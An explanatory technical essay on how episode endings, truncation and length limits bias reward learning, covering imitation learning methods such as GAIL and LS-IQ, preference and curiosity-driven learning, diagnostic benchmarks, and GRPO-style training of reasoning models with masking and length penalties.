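The best support for AIRL's formula is its success in the tests by Orsini and colleagues once the absorbing state had a learned reward. They scored each formula by the 95th percentile of its results over many random settings, which is roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 tries, so their conclusion depends less on one lucky or unlucky configuration than the conclusions of the two smaller studies do. But in all five of their tasks with variable episode lengths, an early ending was a failure, because the robot fell or the hand dropped a pen, so good and bad early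 endings could not be mixed up by sharing an absorbing state.

Orsini and colleagues also tested the reward formula from a method called FAIRL, −h × eʰ, where h is AIRL's reward. This reward can take both signs, giving +0.24 at D = 0.1 and −19.8 at D = 0.9, but it did much worse than the other formulas, mainly with algorithms that use a replay buffer. The researchers suspect that its extreme values were the cause.

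A reward that can be positive or negative can also create a survival bias, as the robot-arm reward of Scherer and colleagues shows. They made the reward negative everywhere to avoid this. In theory, this should not have been necessary, because they prove that the original reward equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But as with the driving rewards, that guarantee fails if episodes can end and the final state's potential is not zero.

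### Fixed values for endings in LS-IQ

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, developed a method that doesn't need a discriminator. It belongs to a family called *inverse Q-learning*, which directly learns Q(s, a), the estimated return from taking action a in state s. The reward is then whatever makes these estimates consistent:

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

The earlier method IQ-Learn set V to zero after every ending, so it had the same bias as GAIL. Al-Hafez and colleagues proved that a version of IQ-Learn with a penalty on large rewards is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, a positive one for the expert's steps and a negative one for the learner's. In their Humanoid test, the two rewards were 2 and −2.

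Because the rewards are fixed, the value of the absorbing state is r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this is 200 if the expert's episode ended and −200 if the learner's did. When the learner falls, the target for its last step is therefore −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200. With IQ-Learn's treatment, the target would be −2.

On Humanoid, agents trained with the new treatment learned to walk, and their estimates for steps that ended an episode approached −200. Without it, those estimates stayed between −2 and −6, and some training runs failed. In those runs, the agent's estimates for ordinary steps were about as low as those for falling, or lower, so it had little reason to stay upright. In another test, a point had to reach a target without entering a red area that ended the episode. The agent with the corrected values reached the target consistently, but IQ-Learn did not.

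The treatment of endings was only one of several changes. Setting the target to 200 for every expert step, instead of bootstrapping it, also improved performance significantly. Limiting the estimates to the possible range, from −200 to 200, kept them from growing out of control.

In these tests, ending early meant failing, but the formulas suggest that in GoToDoor, LS-IQ could give different values to opening the red door and opening a wrong one. Like DAC, it has no label for success or failure, but it gives a value to the step that ends the episode, and that step shows which door the agent opened. If the expert and learner open the red door equally often, the expert's target of 200 and the learner's target of −200 average to 0. Only the learner opens the wrong doors, so their value is −200.

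### Drones that end at the goal or in a tree

In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) used LS-IQ to train a simulated drone with a depth camera to fly around obstacles at about 7 metres per second. An episode ended when the drone reached its goal or hit something.

Training was unstable when the absorbing-state rewards were 2 for the expert and −2 for the learner. The drone could receive a high reward for ending an episode even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. Kim and colleagues therefore lowered the expert's value to 0 and kept the learner's at −2, and they report that this greatly improved obstacle avoidance.

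The likely benefit of this change is that no ending now brings a large bonus, which the value estimate could wrongly extend to similar-looking positions beside a tree. The change probably did not help by separating good endings from bad ones more clearly, because it halves the gap between them. By the same averaging as in GoToDoor, again with γ = 0.99, it lowers a good ending that expert and learner share from 0 to about −100, while a crash stays at −200.

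RAPID also calculates the absorbing state's value directly from the formula, because bootstrapping it was unstable. Kostrikov and colleagues had found the opposite with DAC. The results probably differ because DAC's reward for the absorbing state keeps changing during training, whereas RAPID's reward, and therefore the calculated value, is constant.

Kim and colleagues compared RAPID with a version of LS-IQ that had the same network and settings but the original treatment of endings. Each flew 30 times through each test forest towards a goal 60 metres away. With one tree per 80 square metres, RAPID flew an average of 64 metres and LS-IQ 40. With one tree per 25 square metres, RAPID averaged 40 metres and LS-IQ 19. RAPID was also slightly faster in both forests, so it did not avoid trees simply by slowing down. The comparison does not separate the effect of the lower reward from that of the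 direct calculation.

Some endings are better left without a value of their own, such as the emergency stops that Pronovost and colleagues record as truncations. When the stops were treated as terminations, the agent lost so much later reward that the effect outweighed the term meant to keep the agent close to its original policy. Truncation would not suit a drone that hits a tree, because the drone cannot fly on afterwards.

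## Preference learning and curiosity when the end signal reveals the task

Some agents learn from people's judgements of short video clips, or from a reward they generate themselves when they meet something unexpected. Unlike imitation learners, they have no expert recordings, and the designer gives them no reward. If such an agent can detect the end of an episode, it already has information about the task, because the designer had to decide what counts as falling over or finishing before writing the rule that ends episodes.

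### Learning from pairs of video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the task's reward. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase a predicted reward.
2. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one.
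3. The program adjusted a neural network, the *reward model*, so that its predicted rewards explained the person's choices.

The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. With R(A) and R(B) as the two sums, it predicts that the person will choose clip A with probability

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If R(A) is higher by 2, the person should choose A about 88% of the time. The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task. Its results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed.

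Christiano and colleagues noticed that the usual termination rules reveal part of the task even when the reward is hidden. An agent could therefore have done well without learning much from the human comparisons, so they removed all variable-length episodes.

In the robotics tasks, the simulator normally stops an episode when the robot leaves a permitted range, for example by falling over. The researchers let the episode continue and changed the hidden reward to penalize being out of range. The agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons.

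The Atari games still restarted when they ended, but the program no longer signaled lost lives or endings to the agent, so many games became one continuous episode for the learning algorithm. In the experiments where a computer made the comparisons using the hidden reward, the researchers replaced each ending with a penalty, except in Pong. They also blacked out the score, since an agent could have read the reward from the screen.

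The agent could still learn that dying was bad, but now from the human feedback that the experiment was meant to test. The judges' instructions described any clip that showed a death as definitely bad and told them to treat a clip from after a death as average play.

The paper reports no results with the original endings left in, so it does not show how much those endings would have helped. Its description of the Atari changes is also slightly unclear because the same appendix lists a standard setting that ends an episode whenever the agent loses a life.

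Agents could still stall when the endings were hidden. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of what makes good play in Pong. The resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

### Curiosity without an end signal

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents without human feedback and hid the end signal from them. One neural network turned each screen into a list of numbers, and a second predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action. The agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction, so it received more reward in places the second network could not yet predict well.

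The curiosity reward is a squared error, so it cannot be negative. If it dropped to zero permanently at death, it would work partly as an alive bonus. Burda and colleagues point out that in some Atari games, an agent can get a high score from a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 on death. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life by missing the ball, so keeping it in play both prolongs the game and breaks bricks.

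Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal and always bootstrapped, even across a death. Dying became an ordinary step that took the agent back to the start of the game. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 1 per step wherever it is. Death lowers its discounted return by 100 with an end signal, but has no effect on the return without one. If the opening is so familiar that the agent receives only 0.2 per step there, and it needs 100 steps to get back to less familiar parts of the game, death lowers the return by about 51 even without the signal. In practice the agents did avoid dying, which the researchers attribute to the predictable opening.

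The experiments covered 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game's own score only to evaluate the agents. The curious agent beat a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games when the first network was trained to pick out what the agent's actions affect, and in 70% when that network was random and untrained. The appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of training. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels.

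In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do even worse than random play. In Pong, episodes grew longer while the score stopped rising, because the agent was maximising the number of bounces. When two curious players faced each other, their rallies eventually became so long that the emulator malfunctioned, cycling through background colours and ignoring the players' actions. A designer who wanted points would consider this stalling, although neither an end signal nor an alive bonus had encouraged it.

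Burda and colleagues showed that agents driven by curiosity can learn to play competently without an end signal. They did not train matching agents with the signal left on, so their study does not measure how much the signal had helped earlier curious agents. They say only that earlier work on learning without a designed reward had neglected the issue.

### One bit of information

The documentation of the imitation library points out that knowing the sign of the reward is enough to solve CartPole or MountainCar. The sign is one bit of information, so an algorithm that chose it at random and then trained well would solve each task about half the time.

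Many algorithms tend to produce rewards of one sign even before training. GAIL did this on Hopper, where it reached a third of the expert's score with an untrained discriminator. An algorithm whose rewards are always positive should do well on CartPole and badly on MountainCar, whatever it has learned from people. The developers warn that such tests can produce illusory differences between algorithms, or between two versions of the same algorithm.

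Their library therefore stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the preference method of Christiano and colleagues on episodes of varying length. The user can switch this check off. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner visits. Both methods learn from individual steps, so they cannot exploit episode length.

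### Tasks built to close the leak or expose it

A companion project, seals (Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications), supplies fixed-length versions of common benchmarks. Its versions of the MuJoCo robots omit episode boundaries and other clues to the reward. imitation's *Benchmark Summary* reports results on the seals versions of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2D.

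The Atari versions are less thorough. According to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, their episodes have a constant length, but most still show the score on the screen. Christiano and colleagues had masked the score.

Joining several episodes into one long one can also reveal where each episode ended. A code change to seals, described on GitHub, concerns a program that restarts the environment automatically. If the next observation comes from the new episode, the agent sees a sudden jump, which may leak some information. The same applies to any Atari agent that sees the game restart, even if the program sends no end signal.

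Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a pair of tasks to expose a bias towards long or short episodes. Each task has three states, and the agent can move back and forth between the first two for up to ten steps or go from the second to the third, which ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep moving, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave at once. An algorithm that always favours rewards of one sign can pass only one of the two tasks.

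The team ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps. The imitation algorithms learned from an optimal expert, and the preference method learned from comparisons based on the true reward. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and a score of 1 is optimal.

| Algorithm and version | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, from the imitation library | Expert level (1) | Worse than random (below 0) |
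| GAIL, from Stable Baselines | Expert level (1) | Worse than random (below 0) |
| GAIL, from Fu's code | Worse than random (below 0) | Expert level (1) |
| Preference comparisons | Random to expert, depending on the seed | Random to expert, depending on the seed |

Three versions of GAIL gave opposite results on tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. On a benchmark such as Hopper, a researcher might have attributed the best version's performance to better imitation.

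A score below zero can mean very different things in the two tasks. If the agent starts in the first state, a random policy lasts about four steps. Leaving as early as possible takes two steps and scores about −0.3 on EarlyTerm+. Never leaving scores about −3.3 on EarlyTerm−, though Freire and colleagues clip such values at −1.

The preference method failed for a different reason. It compared clips of equal length, and every step in a task has the same reward, so every comparison was a tie. The reward model learned nothing and kept its initial values, which happened to have the right sign in some runs.

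### Why comparisons leave a constant open

The ties in EarlyTerm are an extreme case of a general problem, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* analyses. Knox and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind the driving audit, start from the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. Suppose two clips both have k steps, and the reward model adds a constant c to every step. The difference between their sums is then

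(R(A) + kc) − (R(B) + kc) = R(A) − R(B)

The constant c cancels, so it does not affect the predicted choices. More comparisons of this kind do not help identify c, because every value fits them equally well.

That matters in a variable-horizon task. In the example of the goal and the pit, the agent behaved as intended only if c was between −1/9 and 1/90. Even a perfect reward model trained on equal-length clips could have any value of c, including one outside that range.

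In practice, some other part of the program sets the constant. Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to an average of zero, which was harmless because their episodes did not vary in length. Other teams have penalised large rewards or used functions that keep rewards within a fixed range. According to Knox and colleagues, these teams do not discuss what their choices imply about the behaviour people want.

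The problem is milder in language models trained on human comparisons. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known projects treat each response as a segment with a single step. If the reward model gives one score to a whole response, adding a constant to the reward changes the scores of long and short responses by the same amount, so it favours neither.

### Anchoring the reward at the end

One way to determine the constant is to include clips in which the episode ends early. The program fills the remaining steps with the absorbing state and sets that state's reward to zero. The clips still have the same length, but they differ in how many steps receive the constant.

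Suppose a person compares two three-step clips from a task where only the reward per step matters. The agent finishes on the first step in the first clip and keeps moving for all three steps in the second. If each step gives −1, the rewards sum to −1 and −3, and the formula predicts that the person will prefer the first clip 88% of the time. If each step gives +1, the sums are 1 and 3, and the prediction falls to 12%. The person's choices can now distinguish the two rewards.

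Knox and colleagues tested this with 1,812 human comparisons of three-step clips, in which a van moved across a grid towards a destination worth 50 points. The van lost 50 points if it hit a sheep, which also ended the episode, and 1 or 2 points for most moves. With all the comparisons, the usual formula led to a nearly optimal policy. When the researchers removed the pairs with early endings, the score fell to −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal.

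A score that low suggests that the van avoided every ending and kept losing points by driving around, because the 50-point penalty for a sheep applies only once. The human judgments of the remaining clips had not changed, but the program no longer had the evidence that determined the constant.

The researchers call their correction imperfect. It assumes that people give the time after an ending a value of zero, which the comparisons do not show. A person might instead prefer an early finish because the van can then start another delivery. The reward model could fit that preference only by changing the rewards before the end, which could make those rewards wrong.

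### Judging clips by what they give up

Knox and colleagues' main proposal is to change the formula. They suggest that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how much worse it leaves the agent than the best behaviour would have. If V* is the best return available from a state and nothing happens at random, then

regret = V*(first state) − (rewards in the clip + V*(last state))

Suppose a goal is five steps away and each step gives −1, so V* at the start is −5. A clip with two steps towards the goal earns −2 and leaves the agent where V* is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip with two steps away from the goal also earns −2, but it leaves the agent where V* is −7, so its regret is 4. The usual formula treats the clips as equal because their rewards are the same. The regret formula predicts that a person will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

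Adding a constant to the reward now changes the predicted preferences. If each step gave +1, the best policy would be to wander for ever. Neither clip would prevent that, so both would have zero regret, and the formula would predict that people choose each clip equally often. A person who consistently prefers the clip heading for the goal therefore gives evidence against the +1 reward, even though neither clip includes an ending.

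Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons generated by regret, the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one. On the delivery task without early endings, the regret formula scored 0.999, compared with −12.7 for the usual formula. It also predicted people's choices better, with an average cross-entropy of 0.57 (lower is better), compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing.

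The regret formula's advantage over the usual formula was smaller when the data included early endings. In 100 randomly generated grid tasks, each formula was used to generate artificial comparisons and then to learn from them. With 3,000 comparisons, the regret formula led to nearly optimal behaviour in 96 tasks and the usual formula in 91. With 10 comparisons, the figures were 66 and 52. Much of the failure on the delivery task therefore came from the missing endings, though the regret formula also worked better with little data.

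Regret is harder to calculate. It requires the best return under a reward the program is still learning, and each change to the reward can change the best policy. The researchers approximated it using policies prepared in advance, which for the delivery task came from 70 reward functions. This is practical on a small grid, but they did not test it on robots or video games.

The regret formula also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. When Knox and colleagues fitted a more flexible formula to the human choices, the value of a clip's first state had only about half the weight it has in the regret formula. People seemed to consider the agent's opportunities, but less fully than the theory requires.

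### Tasks that really do end

Fixed-length episodes can look artificial because some tasks have a natural end. A delivery is over when the van arrives, and a robot carrying a glass has no reason to continue after dropping it. Converting every task to a fixed length also gives up the faster training that early endings allow.

The imitation library's developers accept variable-length episodes in three cases. A researcher may want to study the bias itself, or a programmer may need to check that an algorithm still runs on such episodes. The third case is a task with a simple ending condition and a complicated goal, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that stop if it falls over. The learner can infer from the ending condition that it should stay upright, but not how to turn the cube. The developers still want researchers to disclose prominently that they used variable-length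 episodes.

This exception is reasonable, and it suggests a check for any task: researchers can train one agent with a constant positive reward and another with a constant negative one, keep the episode endings, and compare how well each performs. In the Minigrid tests, agents trained with a constant penalty solved Empty every time but never solved RedBlueDoors. A high score on RedBlueDoors therefore shows that an agent learned something beyond the reward's sign, while success on Empty is little evidence that a learned reward is good.

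Testing only on fixed-length episodes cannot reveal whether a learned reward has the wrong constant, because the constant does not affect the best policy there. If an engineer then uses the same reward to train a delivery van whose episodes end on arrival, the van may learn to avoid its destination. Fixed-length tests are still the better way to find out what an algorithm has learned from people, but a pair like EarlyTerm is a useful addition for a system whose tasks will have endings. seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* lists both halves of the pair.

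### Variable-length benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the tasks that prompted the warning. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) list CartPole, MountainCar, Ant, Humanoid and Atari games as the most common benchmarks for imitation learning. The standard versions of all these tasks can end early. Gavenski and Rodrigues criticise the benchmarks for other reasons, mainly that agents are trained and tested under the same conditions.

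Their replacement, Labyrinth, also has episodes of varying length. The agent must find its way through a maze and can take no further action once it reaches the goal. In one version, some tiles are thin ice, and stepping on one ends the episode in failure. In the basic version, a constant penalty could teach an agent to look for the exit, but the agent would still have to learn to read the walls, because the test uses mazes absent from the training data. Much as in the Rubik's cube example, the ending reveals the goal but doesn't remove the main difficulty.

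*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) uses two tasks in which episodes can end early. In one, an agent has to collect five health boxes, and the episode ends when it has them all or hits a wall. In the other, it has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode. The sign of the reward is not enough in either task, because a constant penalty would encourage the agent to crash quickly. The teacher also trains on an explicit reward, so the endings are not its only clue to the task.

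These examples show that variable-length tests are still used, but there are too few examples to show how common such tests are. The ice version of Labyrinth also has a problem with its end signal. The example code flags reaching the goal as `done` but falling through the ice as `truncated`, so a learner that follows the Gymnasium convention would bootstrap after the fall, as if the agent could have kept walking.

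## Reasoning models trained under a length limit

Training programs for language models also have to record how each episode ended. A model solving a mathematics problem may finish its answer or reach a length limit partway through a sound solution. The usual scoring treats the unfinished solution as a wrong answer.

### Writing an answer as an episode

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. One token is a stop marker, which completes the answer and terminates the episode. If the answer reaches the maximum length first, the program truncates it.

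Because the model chooses when to stop, training can change the length of its answers. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer answer lets the model reason and correct itself more, but it also takes more compute and leaves more room for errors to build up.

A *reasoning model* writes out its intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before its final answer. A checking program compares the final answer with the known solution and might give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A response cut off by the length limit usually has no final answer, so it gets 0 however good the reasoning was.

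For the walking robots, the fix was to bootstrap at the time limit. If a reasoning model would have gone on to solve the problem 60% of the time, the right target at the limit would be 0.6. But the most common training method for reasoning models has no value estimate to bootstrap from.

### Learning from a group of answers

That method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It avoids the expense of training a second network to estimate values by comparing several answers to the same question:

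1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *group-relative advantage*.
4. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

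Suppose four of eight answers are correct, two are wrong and two hit the length limit. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct answers have an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and the other four have −1. Training therefore penalizes the reasoning in a truncated answer as much as the reasoning in a wrong one, even if the truncated answer needed only a few hundred more tokens. If all eight answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

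### Punishing, masking or tapering

The program can keep the −1, or it can mask the two truncated answers so that they don't affect the update. If it also excludes them from the average, the correct answers get an advantage of 0.71 and the wrong ones get −1.41. The designer can also reduce the reward gradually as an answer approaches the limit.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, makes the case against simple punishment. Its researchers argue that a penalty for truncation adds noise to the reward, because it can punish a sound line of reasoning just for being long. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They then added five changes to GRPO, one after another, starting with masking:

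| Version | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| + masking of truncated answers | 36 |
| + more freedom to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + only questions with both right and wrong answers | 50 |

Masking added six points, or about two more problems solved, averaged over 32 attempts at the test. Each row of the table includes the changes above it, so it does not show how much masking would have helped if the researchers had added it last.

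The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480, where the program stops the answer. For an answer of L tokens, it is

- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if L is above 20,480

An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty range, so it loses 0.5. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so the total is 0.5 if this answer is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. A correct answer that finishes exactly at the limit still gets 0, which is more than any wrong answer gets. The reward now falls slightly with each extra token near the limit, instead of dropping from 1 to −1 when the program cuts the answer off.

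### Masking works best when the limit is short

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared masking truncated answers with giving them a negative reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in stages, with length limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage, they tested both methods from the same starting model.

At the 8K limit, about 30% of answers were initially too long, and masking clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16K and had almost disappeared at 24K. At 32K, the model did better when truncated answers were penalized. The table shows the 32K results on two years of AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

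| Treatment at 32K | Limit in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Punished | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Punished | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The differences on AIME are small. The researchers put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a 1.2-point gap could easily be chance. The gap of about three points on the newer programming test is better evidence. They attribute the result to the penalized model's shorter answers, more of which fit within 32K.

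Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern with models of 8 billion parameters. Masking truncated answers helped substantially at a limit of 8K tokens but much less at 20K. At 8K, more of the truncated answers were long but sensible reasoning, which a penalty would have discouraged. At 20K, more of them were repetitive text that never ended.

The study also shows that masking led to shorter answers at 8K. A likely reason is that a masked answer cannot earn a positive advantage either, so training reinforces only solutions that fit. At 20K, models trained with masking wrote longer answers than those trained without it, probably because they were not penalized for running over the limit.

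In models that had already learned to follow instructions, a growing share of the overlong answers during training were repetitive text that failed to stop. With masking, the share fell and stayed low. The researchers suggest that masking helps a model learn when to stop, but the share would also fall if the model wrote more overlong answers that were not repetitive.

These results mostly fit the rule for the walking robots, which depends on whether the limit will still apply after training. In the AceReason experiments, the 8K limit applied only in the first stage, while the main tests allowed 32K. Punishing a 10K-token answer therefore discouraged a length the finished model would be allowed to use. The 32K limit, however, was the one the model would face in the main tests. The rule does not explain why the punished model kept its lead when the test allowed 64K, or why an earlier project,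 Skywork-OR1, saw no clear benefit from masking at 8K.

Training first under a short length limit can improve a model's accuracy after the limit is raised. During AceReason's 8K stage, the average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. The model then reached 56.7% in the 16K stage, compared with 51.8% when the 8K stage was skipped. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to reason more concisely under the short limit.

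### Why wrong answers grow

Training can favour long answers even if it never truncates one and the reward ignores length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced such a bias to how GRPO averages its updates. GRPO first averages over the tokens within each answer, which divides the answer's advantage by its length.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1:

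- with 1,000 tokens, each token gets −1/1,000 = −0.001
- with 10,000 tokens, each token gets −1/10,000 = −0.0001

Each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the punishment. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update should apply the full advantage to every token. Dividing by length has the same effect as scoring the 10,000-token answer as a tenth as bad, so longer wrong answers get less punishment.

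For correct answers, the effect is reversed, because a short answer is reinforced more strongly per token than a long one. The model therefore learns to write short correct answers and long wrong ones, so its answers tend to get longer on questions it usually fails.

The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of the length of the answer. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. With that division, a single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct.

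In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

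When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging may have caused part of the growth. They did not retrain R1-Zero, so the size of that part is unknown.

This bias appeared in code before GRPO existed. The same researchers found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they list, although PPO's formula does not divide by the length of the answer. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. Similarly, adding a constant to a robot's reward at each step is harmless only when all episodes have the same length.

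*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a different training method, under which a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as fairly minor in GRPO, because the effects of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within an update. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that limits updates one whole answer at a time. The balance should be weakest on hard questions, where most answers are wrong.

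DAPO also removes the bias within a group, by giving every token equal weight. It adds up the updates for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. With the two wrong answers above, every token in both answers gets −1/11,000. DAPO introduced this change partly because very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which ordinary GRPO punished too weakly. In the *Tricks or Traps?* experiments, the change helped models fresh from pretraining, but the older averaging usually worked better for models that had already learned to follow instructions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, presents Dr. GRPO and DAPO as standard fixes.

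### A penalty that turns against correct answers

Many designers add a length penalty because long answers are slow and expensive. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a penalty can make GRPO discourage correct reasoning. In the paper's example, the model writes six answers. The three correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Without a penalty, each correct answer has a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1.

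The designer then reduces the rewards of correct answers according to their length, to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answers still get 0, so the order looks right. But the group's average is now 0.255, and the 4,000-token answer falls below it. Its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17, and training makes this correct solution less likely. (The two figures use slightly different formulas for the standard deviation. With the first formula throughout, the second figure would be −0.18.)

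Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny penalty severe. Suppose a group has four correct answers, three with a reward of 1 and a longer one with 0.99. The longer answer has an advantage of −1.73. It would have the same advantage if its reward were 0.5, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. DAPO avoids this case by dropping questions that the model answers correctly every time.

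A negative advantage for a long correct answer can be harmless. The group in the example contains two shorter solutions, and the penalty is meant to move the model towards them. The danger is greater on hard questions, where the model may be able to find only a long solution, or where a short correct answer may have been luck.

DRPO compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another. Shorter ones get more weight, but all of them get a positive weight. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simple school mathematics problems, the method shortened answers by 77% and lost 1.1% in performance. The next-best method shortened them by 68% and lost 4.3%.

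### Penalties that reward giving up

With a stronger penalty, a model can earn more by not attempting the question. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens and a proper solution takes 8,000. If the model solves the question 60% of the time, trying earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, while an almost empty answer earns about 0. Like the agent that steps into the pit, the model does best by ending the episode at once. This termination bias is the reverse of the survival bias that an alive bonus creates.

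Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) observed this tendency in training in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. When they added a separate length term to the reward, at any strength they chose, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy fell severely. They also tried a penalty from the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, which compares each answer's length with the shortest and longest in its group, and training collapsed. In their view, it collapsed because a wrong answer could still gain reward by being shorter.

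Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes that incentive, but the model can still become too brief. With one such penalty, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. The average answer had about 1,300 tokens instead of 5,800. On the harder AIME 2024, the same penalty left accuracy almost unchanged.

Li, Lou and colleagues instead multiply the task reward by a number that falls as the answer gets longer:

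1/(1 + α × length/average length in the group)

If α is 1, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.5, and one twice as long gets 0.33. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up. The model trained with this reward scored 44.0% on AIME 2024 using about 8,800 tokens per answer, while GRPO scored 41.0% using about 12,900. On MATH500, it scored 88.7% using about 2,400 tokens.

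Ordinary discounting would also multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it. With γ = 0.9999 per token, a correct answer would earn 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000, while a wrong one would still earn 0. Yang and colleagues note that this use of γ is largely unexplored.

A length penalty can also offset another part of the reward that encourages long answers. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. Another model judged its reasoning against a list of criteria, and a longer explanation could satisfy more of them. The researchers added a penalty proportional to length and report that answer length stabilized without collapsing or growing indefinitely. The right strength for such a penalty depends on how much the rest of the reward increases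 with length.

### When to stop

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares many versions of three models trained with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often rose with average length, reached a peak, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. The best penalised version solved 24.7% of problems using about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version solved 19.5% using over 12,000. For a smaller model, the unpenalised version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised one.

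The study also measured how often the most common of many answers to the same problem was correct. This rate kept improving as reasoning got longer, even where single answers became less accurate, because the answers scattered more widely around the correct one. A system that takes the most common of many answers could therefore benefit from longer reasoning than one that gives the user its first answer.

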